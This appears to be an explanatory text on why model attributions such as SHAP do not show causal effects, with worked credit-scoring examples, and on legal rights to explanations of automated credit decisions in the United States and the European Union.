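Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the two kinds of decision with a derivative. Let X₀ be the decision, Y an outcome such as rain, and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the decision then changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct payoff of the decision. Its size depends on Y, so the policymaker needs to predict Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the causal effect of the decision on the outcome.

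Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the first term, because umbrellas do not affect the rain. Only the second matters when deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which is useless unless it brings rain. A forecasting model would rightly give a large attribution to a falling barometer, which is a good reason to take an umbrella, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent the rain.

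### Predicting which operations will be futile

Hip and knee replacements relieve the pain of osteoarthritis, but recovery takes months, so the operation helps only patients who live long enough to recover. About 500,000 people on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, have one each year, and each operation costs roughly $15,000.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 Medicare patients who had such an operation in 2010. They trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on 65,395 of them, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them.

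Overall, 4.2% of the patients died in that period, about the usual yearly rate for people on Medicare. The risk was much higher for the patients the model ranked as riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving those patients' operations to other eligible people with a typical risk of death. The table shows the death rates among the held-out patients and the simulated results for the whole Medicare population.

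| Patients with the highest predicted risk | Share who died | Futile operations averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 |
| Top 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 |
| Top 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 |
| Top 20% | 15.2% | 12,317 |

Replacing the top 10% would redirect $158 million a year but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Most of the gain comes from the top 5%. Extending the rule from 5% to 10% would affect about 24,500 more patients but avert only 2,451 more futile operations, so for each futile operation averted, about nine people who would have lived would have to wait. The model's predictions are not enough to decide whether that is acceptable.

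Prediction may suffice here because doctors already know that the operation's benefits build up over time, so the main unknown is how long the patient will live. It might not suffice if the patients at the highest risk of dying also gained the most from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign of this, since visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary much with predicted risk. The lasso's coefficients do not matter for this use, because the policy would work equally well if the lasso chose different variables in another sample but predicted as well.

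Many decisions that seem to require only a prediction also require an estimate of what an intervention would change. Athey (2019) warns in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* that the people at greatest risk are not always those whom an intervention helps most. For example, a model might accurately predict who will stay unemployed, but a training course could do more for people at moderate risk.

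### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the 1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients had a low enough risk of death to be treated at home. One method produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk than others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

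The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not know what similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could see and change the asthma coefficient.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, with some terms for pairs of inputs, to 14,199 patients from the project. It predicted slightly better than a random forest, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more intensive care. An additive model computes its prediction from the sum of its terms, so these contributions describe the model exactly.

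They would still be dangerous as advice. Suppose 8% of patients with asthma die with intensive care but 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die with ordinary hospital care. An accurate model would predict a risk of 8% for patients with asthma and 11% for the others. A hospital that used these predictions to send the lowest-risk patients home would start with those who have asthma, and their risk would rise to 20%. The prediction of 8% is accurate only if these patients keep getting intensive care.

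Admission to hospital changes the outcome that the model predicts, so in terms of the derivative this is not an umbrella problem. The hospital needs to know each patient's risk under each treatment, but the data contain almost no patients with asthma who stayed at home.

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma curve or having experts redraw it. Deleting it would raise the prediction for patients with asthma to roughly the average, which is still far too low in the invented example. Redrawing it could make the prediction more accurate, but asthma's effect would then come from the doctors' knowledge rather than the data.

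### Where scores and effects come apart

The asthma case is an example of confounding in a broad sense, since treatment differed between the groups and affected survival. Athey gives a more familiar example. Hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so a model that estimates a competitor's occupancy from its prices will correctly predict high occupancy when prices are high. But a hotel that raised all its prices by 5% would probably lose guests. Demand is the confounder, because it raises both prices and occupancy.

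Mediation occurs when an input affects the outcome by changing another input. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulate schools in which parental income P raises school funding F, and both affect graduates' salaries S. Apart from random noise,

F = 2P³ and S = F − P²

If P rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, salaries fall by 0.75. But the rise in P also increases funding by 1.75, so salaries rise by 1. An explanation that changes parental income alone would get the direction of the overall effect wrong, even if the model had learned the salary formula perfectly.

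A model can also use a consequence of the outcome as an input. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a teacher who estimates how many hours students studied from their grades. Grades are a good predictor, but giving a student extra points would not change how long they had studied.

Including a consequence of the outcome as an input can also make the scores of other inputs misleading. A bathroom scale shows a person's weight plus the weight of their clothes. A model that predicts body weight from the reading and the clothes has to subtract the clothes' weight, so a heavy coat gets a negative score even though wearing it does not reduce body weight. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses inputs like the coat, which are connected to the outcome only because both affect a third variable, and proposes a version of Shapley values that uses a causal graph to correct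 the problem.

Finally, people may change their behaviour once a policy targets an input. Athey notes that if a government gives aid to villages that look poor in satellite images, residents may make their homes look poorer. The input then predicts poverty less well than before. A small trial could miss this if the residents did not know how the government chose the villages.

### When partial dependence shows an effect

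Under certain conditions, an ordinary explanation does show a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie point out that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a result about causal effects that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993:

average outcome if someone sets X to v = average over all cases of E[Y | X = v, the case's other inputs]

Here E[Y | …] is the expected outcome for people with those values. If the model's predictions equal these expected outcomes, partial dependence computes the right-hand side. The equation holds if the other inputs meet two conditions:

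- X does not affect any of them.
- Together they block every back-door path between X and Y.

A back-door path is a chain of causal links that connects X to Y and begins with an arrow pointing into X. The usual example is a common cause, such as an illness that lowers people's income and makes them default. Including the illness as an input blocks that path. But if two variables affect a third, as body weight and clothes both affect the scale reading, the path through the third variable is already blocked. Including that variable opens the path, so adding inputs can make a causal interpretation worse.

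The invented lender's score, 0.2 + 0.5H, has a flat partial dependence on income. Suppose the scores equal the true default rates. In one possible world, illness causes both low income and high debt, and income has no effect on debt. Debt then blocks the only back-door path, and the flat curve correctly shows that raising incomes would not reduce defaults.

In another possible world, low income causes high debt, and nothing else links the two. The first condition fails because income affects debt. Raising the incomes of people with low income would lower their default rate from 0.6 to 0.3, but the flat curve shows no effect. The simple averages, which are misleading in the first world, are correct here. Both worlds produce the same table of applicants, so we can't tell from the data or the model which one is real.

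Zhao and Hastie applied the method to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution does not affect the other inputs, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these inputs block all the back-door paths. In the partial dependence plots, prices changed little with pollution until it reached a fairly high level, where they dropped. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or came from confounding that the inputs did not capture. They also stressed that these plots can suggest hypotheses for an experiment or a carefully designed study but cannot replace one.

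To show mediated effects, Loftus and colleagues propose plots in which the other inputs change according to a causal model. For example, when parental income rises, school funding rises too. The plot still shows predictions, which may not match the real outcome. In their example, a random forest's predicted salaries rose with parental income when funding stayed fixed, although the true salaries fell.

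### Shapley values for interventions

Shapley values can also include such responses. The do-Shapley value uses the ordinary Shapley formula but defines the payout as

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

This is the average outcome if someone set the inputs in S to the values they have in the case, and all other variables responded naturally. Causal Shapley values apply the same idea to a model's prediction, and *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA* uses them to study a policy question.

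For the loan applicant with low income and high debt, the causal graph determines which of the two earlier answers is right about the world. In the first world, where illness causes both low income and high debt, setting income to low does not change the expected default rate, so the scores are the same as with marginal removal, 0 for low income and 0.25 for high debt. In the second world, where low income causes high debt, setting income to low raises the expected rate from 0.45 to 0.6, and the scores are the same as with conditional removal, 0.075 for low income and 0.175 for high debt.

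Even the correct do-Shapley value is not the effect of a policy. In the second world, raising this applicant's income would lower the expected default rate by 0.3, four times the score of 0.075. The score is smaller because it compares low income with the average applicant instead of with a higher income, and because it also averages in the order where debt is fixed before income. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure as isolating the total causal effect of an intervention, which seems too strong.

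The method also requires a lot of knowledge. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph, that the data can in principle determine v for every set of inputs, and that every combination of values can occur. The graph may include unmeasured common causes, as long as the data can still determine v for every set.

Witter and colleagues made two of these tasks easier. They prove that it is enough to check whether the data can determine the effect of each single input, rather than of every set. They also use the graph to find sets that must have the same value, which reduces the computation. In the second world, for example, setting both inputs has the same effect as setting debt alone, because income matters only by changing debt. If 20 inputs form a chain in which each affects only the next, there are 21 different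 values to compute instead of about a million. Less favourable graphs may allow no saving.

The accuracy tests compared results with the exact values for graphs learned from data. These tests show that the calculation works, but not that the graphs are correct. *Causal SHAP* (2025) also learns the graph from data, to account for mediators such as smoking and body mass index. Learning the graph helps when the data rule out some possible graphs, but the two loan worlds show that the data may fit several graphs that imply very different policy effects.

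Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, instead ask which characteristics change the effect of a given policy. In a Pennsylvania experiment that offered re-employment bonuses to unemployed people, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting the length of unemployment but second for explaining differences in the bonus's estimated effect. The second ranking would be more useful to an agency choosing whom to offer a bonus.

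That ranking is tentative, however. For one typical participant, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main analysis but averaged −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The experiment also does not show what would happen if a person's number of dependents changed.

### From SHAP rankings to advice

Many published papers skip these causal steps. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. One paper on hotels claimed that its SHAP values showed what drives guests' satisfaction, and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

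Going from a SHAP value to this advice takes two steps, and either can fail. The first is to infer the relationship in the data from the SHAP value. Suppose that each extra point for cleanliness raises a guest's predicted satisfaction by 0.5, and that a guest gave 3 points when the average was 4. Cleanliness then has a SHAP value of −0.5, which could be misread as a negative relationship even though the relationship is positive. Sarpong and Commey found a similar mistake in published papers, which treated a SHAP value as the change in the prediction when the input rises by one unit.

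Ragodos and colleagues tested this first step in simulations where the true relationship was linear. SHAP and LIME often gave the wrong sign, even when the inputs were independent and the model predicted well. This is expected for SHAP because an input below its average gets a score with the opposite sign to its coefficient. Dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its average reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

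The second step, from the relationship to the effect of an intervention, can fail even if the first succeeds. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues tested this step in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated data on 10,000 customers who could renew a subscription. (Lundberg, a co-author, helped to create SHAP.) They trained a boosted model on eight inputs and compared its SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation. The first three inputs in the table had the highest SHAP importance.

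| Input | Direction suggested by SHAP | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive |

A manager who followed the top of the ranking would cut discounts, spend more on advertising and perhaps treat bugs as good for renewals. Most people would be suspicious of the bug result, but the advertising result looks plausible. The company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product a lot or had recently upgraded, and those customers were more likely to renew anyway.

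The model learned a misleading relationship between discounts and renewal because the sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who needed the product less, and the data did not include need. In the simulation's formula, going from no discount to 50% raises a customer's chance of renewal from 50% to only about 54%. One extra unit of need, roughly one standard deviation, directly raises it from 50% to about 78%.

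Double machine learning correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect, because the data included the confounders. It still estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because it could not adjust for need.

Some recent policy research is more careful about the distinction between prediction and causation. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) notes that importance is predictive, not causal, and uses SHAP to screen areas for policy attention. A model can be good at finding areas where few households have broadband. But the paper also adapts an approach that uses SHAP to identify risk factors that people could change, and it relies on the guarantees of Shapley values for this kind of screening. Those guarantees concern how to divide a prediction among the inputs, so they give no reason to expect that changing a highly ranked factor would bring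 more households online.

Ragodos and colleagues recommend using such explanations to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways. This seems right, since all three top-ranked inputs in the subscription example would have led to bad advice.

### What does identify an effect

Economists say that data identify an effect if unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. Accuracy on held-out cases cannot establish that an effect is identified because, as Athey points out, a missing confounder causes the same bias in the training and test data. A model that gets the effect wrong can even predict held-out cases better. In the hotel data, a model that correctly showed that higher prices drive guests away would predict occupancy worse than one that associated high prices with full hotels.

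A randomised experiment is the most reliable solution. If the company in the simulation gave discounts to randomly chosen customers, need would no longer differ systematically between those with and without a discount, and comparing the two groups' renewal rates would show the effect of the discount.

When an experiment is impossible, researchers can sometimes use variation that is close to random:

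- **Instrumental variables:** Something unrelated to the confounders shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only by doing so. For example, a rise in a firm's costs may raise its prices without changing what customers want.
- **Difference-in-differences:** Researchers compare changes over time in places that adopted a policy early with changes in places that had not yet adopted it. They have to assume that both would otherwise have changed in the same way.
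- **Regression discontinuity:** If only customers with revenue above $5,000 a month qualify for an offer, those just above the limit should closely resemble those just below it.

If none of these is available, the remaining option is to build an explicit causal model and defend each assumption. Analysts have to say what affects the treatment, which of those factors they measured, and which inputs the treatment might change. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for an input when its role is unclear, because leaving out a confounder can create an effect that does not exist. But controlling for the wrong input can also create a false effect, as in the bathroom scale example.

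A prediction system also needs this kind of evaluation when officials start to use it. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, a co-author's post about a working paper by Liu, Raji, Zhou and others, explains that introducing such a system is itself a policy change. The system should therefore be compared with how officials would have decided without it. A city could randomly choose which welfare offices receive a new risk score first, and then compare what happens to people served by offices with and without the score.

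## Explaining decisions to the people they affect

A city that tries out a risk score in some welfare offices learns whether the score helps on average, but a person turned down because of the score wants to know why. Attributions suit this question better than questions about policy effects because it concerns the model and its decision. Laws in the United States and the European Union require lenders to explain why they turned an applicant down, but the laws differ in what counts as an explanation.

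### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants refused credit in the United States to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to name the principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or report that the applicant's score was too low.

According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can simply give "length of residence" as a reason.

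A list of the few most negative attributions nearly meets this duty if it describes the model that made the decision. Conditional removal is risky here because it can put an input on the list that the model doesn't use.

The duty to give reasons still stood in late 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, finalised an overhaul that took effect on 21 July. The law firm Orrick lists its three principal changes in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), and none concerns this duty.

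### From attributions to stated reasons

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600 on this formula:

score = 579 + 3 × years of credit history + 20 × monthly income − 25 × missed payments − 4 × card debt − 2 × car loan

Amounts are in thousands of euros, and the formula counts payments missed in the past year. One applicant scores 548, so the lender refuses her.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two averages are different baselines for the same attribution. Because the formula is linear, each factor's SHAP value with marginal removal is its coefficient times the applicant's difference from the average.

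| Input | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Contribution | Average of those who just passed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 2 | 12 | −30 | 5 | −9 |
| Monthly income | 2 | 3 | −20 | 2.3 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −15 | 0.2 | −20 |
| Card debt | 6 | 2.5 | −14 | 3 | −12 |
| Car loan | 14 | 8.5 | −11 | 9 | −10 |
| Score | 548 | 638 | −90 | 605 | −57 |

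If the lender states two reasons, the first baseline gives a short credit history and a low income, and the second gives a missed payment and card debt. The two notices share no reasons, yet both are accurate and follow a method that the commentary accepts. The second baseline seems more useful to a refused applicant because it shows how she differed from people who barely qualified for a loan.

Grouping inputs changes the order again. If the lender combines card debt and the car loan into "total debt", its contribution is −25 with the first baseline, which ranks it second, and −22 with the second baseline, which ranks it first. The cut-off also matters, because a notice limited to four reasons omits the car loan under the first baseline and income under the second.

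The applicant can't do much about the length of her credit history. Each year adds 3 points, so closing the 52-point gap by waiting would take more than 17 years. The commentary still forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. That is sensible, since she is entitled to know the real reasons, but an honest notice may contain little useful advice.

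For more complicated models, the reasons may also change when the lender retrains with another random seed. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data and could each rank first about half the time. Each notice could still accurately describe the model used for that decision.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

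In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

According to the judgment, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. The statement about weights explained little, even if it was true, because one unusual value can account for most of a score when all the weights are equal.

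The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The purpose of the explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision.

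In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union says that one appropriate form of explanation could be for the company to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the applicant in the table, the lender could say that each extra €1,000 of monthly income adds 20 points and that she needed 52 more.

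The Court did not rule on attribution methods. A short list of contributions would help show which data mattered, and it is easier to read than a formula. But it does not describe how the model combines the inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for nonlinear models, SHAP values cannot reliably show how the result would respond to a change in the inputs. A list alone is therefore probably not enough, but it might well be if it came with tests of how the result responds to a few such changes.

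### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing. The same Court had already interpreted this condition broadly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on these laws, explains that an agency's score counts as the decision if it plays a determining role in the lender's choice.

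The new Consumer Credit Directive goes further, because its right applies whenever a credit assessment merely involves automated processing of personal data. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement them. Under Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), consumers can demand three things from the lender:

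- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision
- a chance to express their own point of view
- a review of the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell them that it did, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

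An attribution list shows how the inputs affected the score, but it leaves out the risks, such as how often the model is wrong about people with short credit histories. It also can't replace the review, which requires someone to reconsider the case.

The EU's AI Act contains a third right, in *Article 86* (official text from the AI Act Service Desk). If a decision affects a person significantly and, in their view, adversely, they can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system in making it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness.

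Attributions could help to identify the main elements of a decision, but they do not show the system's role in it. Two lenders could use the same model and produce the same attributions even if only one lets its staff overrule the score. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should also let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, neither of which a list of contributions would show.

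The right in Article 86 seems to be in force already but to have little to apply to before 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems like credit scoring as high-risk.

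Even then, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. People refused credit will mostly rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, and Article 86 may matter more for decisions about jobs or public benefits.

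### "With this income you would have been accepted"

The change in the data that the Court mentioned is a counterfactual explanation, a description of what would have had to be different to change the decision. To find one, a program searches for the input values closest to the applicant's own that would bring the score up to the pass mark. This requires no baseline or averaging over orders, and running the model on the new values confirms that the decision changes.

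The refused applicant needs 52 more points. Each of these changes would give her exactly 600:

- an income of €4,600 a month instead of €2,000
- no card debt and no car loan
- one more year of credit history, no card debt and no missed payment in the past year.

All three are true of the model. Which one is closest depends on how the program compares €1,000 of income with €1,000 of debt or a year of waiting, so the lender still has to make a choice. Counterfactuals can also differ from the stated reasons. The missed payment is the top reason under the second baseline, but the lender would have refused her even without it, because she would have scored 573.

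A counterfactual is about the application she made and may not predict what happens to her next one. To pay off €20,000 on an income of €2,000 a month, she would probably have to borrow elsewhere, which could add a new debt to her file. The lender might also retrain its model or raise the pass mark before she returns. It could rule this out by promising to honour the old formula for a year.

Such a promise cannot make the applicant more likely to repay. If an illness caused both her low income and her debts, as in one of the earlier loan worlds, a raise might get her the loan without reducing her risk of default. This matters to her as well as the lender, because she could be left with a debt she cannot pay.

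### Proxies for protected traits

Even when a lender explains every refusal accurately, outcomes can still differ widely between groups. Cickovic and Serafino cite the Apple Card controversy of 2019, when women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, but the absence of gender from the inputs could not have proved that.

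The simple loan score, 0.2 + 0.5H, shows why. Suppose that 70% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants have high debt, and that the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.5. It refuses 70% of the women and 30% of the men. Marginal removal gives sex an attribution of exactly zero, because sex is not an input to the model. Every refused woman gets a notice that accurately lists high debt as the reason.

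An auditor has to compare the results for the two groups to find such a gap, which requires knowing who belongs to which. The Digital Omnibus makes this easier in the EU by letting providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission.

Attributions can then help locate the source of the gap. If everyone's contributions use the same baseline, the difference between two groups' average scores equals the sum of the differences in their average contributions. In the example, women score 0.55 on average and men 0.35, and debt accounts for the whole difference of 0.2.

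This breakdown is less reliable when inputs are correlated. Caraker and colleagues warn that an audit that uses SHAP to look for proxies may reach a different conclusion each time someone retrains the model. Their warning applies to identifying which input is the proxy. An auditor can calculate the gap itself without attributions, because it is a difference between average predictions.

Whether the gap is illegal is a separate question. The consumer law organisation NCLC describes disparate impact as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but harm people in a protected group. In its April 2026 rule, the CFPB said that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never taken that view before, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule. Courts may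 disagree with the agency, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

Deliberate discrimination, including through a proxy, remains illegal. A zero attribution for the protected trait is also poor evidence that a lender did not discriminate deliberately, since a lender that wanted to discriminate would have good reason to leave the trait out of the model.

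### Do attributions help people decide?

A human review is more useful if the reviewer can tell when the model is wrong. Experiments give only modest support for the idea that attributions help with this, although they could help by showing the reviewer that a score depends on something irrelevant and should be overruled.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method with three professional fraud analysts, who judged real transactions. The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations to the score recovered only part of the loss.

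The experiment had only three analysts, and some of its features did not match their usual work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) changed those features in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* and, in contrast to the earlier result, found no evidence that the explanations added anything to the data and the score.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the clinical experiments described here. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some clinicians saw only a model's predictions, while others also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced those predictions. The researchers made some of the models systematically biased, for example towards diagnosing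 pneumonia in older patients. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations were supposed to help clinicians notice the bias, but the improvement of about 2 points was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so a useful benefit remains possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have fully offset the harm from the biased model.

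Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients, and compared their choices with those of experts. Recommendations from a model did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, they chose significantly worse than they did without the model.

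In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among about 1,600 members of the public. The participants judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with a model's help, but no better when they saw explanations than when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

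None of these experiments tested loan officers reviewing refusals, and they used several kinds of explanation, not all of them attributions. Still, a lender should not assume that reviewers who see SHAP values will catch more mistakes. It could find out by planting known errors among the cases and comparing reviewers who see the values with reviewers who don't.

### Attributions for debugging and audit

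Attributions are easier to justify when the user is looking for faults and can check what they find. LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, and Integrated Gradients highlighted the name "Charles" in the question classifier. A developer who sees this can look at the training data, change the input or retrain the model without the word. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer has lost some time, whereas an applicant who receives a wrong reason may contest the wrong thing.

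Attributions can also help people find errors in their own data. If the refused applicant never missed a payment, she can see from the notice which record to dispute. The lender can run the model again to find that correcting the record would raise her score only to 573.

Auditors can investigate further than applicants because they can access the model. Under the ruling in CK's case, a company that considers the requested information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria can no longer apply a general rule that lets trade secrets override the right of access.

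Explanations can be false. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information CK received was untrue. An expert it appointed wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that material, an auditor could recalculate her score and compare it with what the company had told her.

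An auditor with such access can test the model as well as read its attributions. Cickovic and Serafino suggest examining how a model's outputs change under structured "what if" variations, instead of treating attributions as the main way to understand it. The two methods work well together. For example, the Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to base an assessment exclusively on credit history. If the attributions for a sample of applicants are close to zero for every other input, the auditor can enter very different incomes and debts for the same people and see whether any decision changes.
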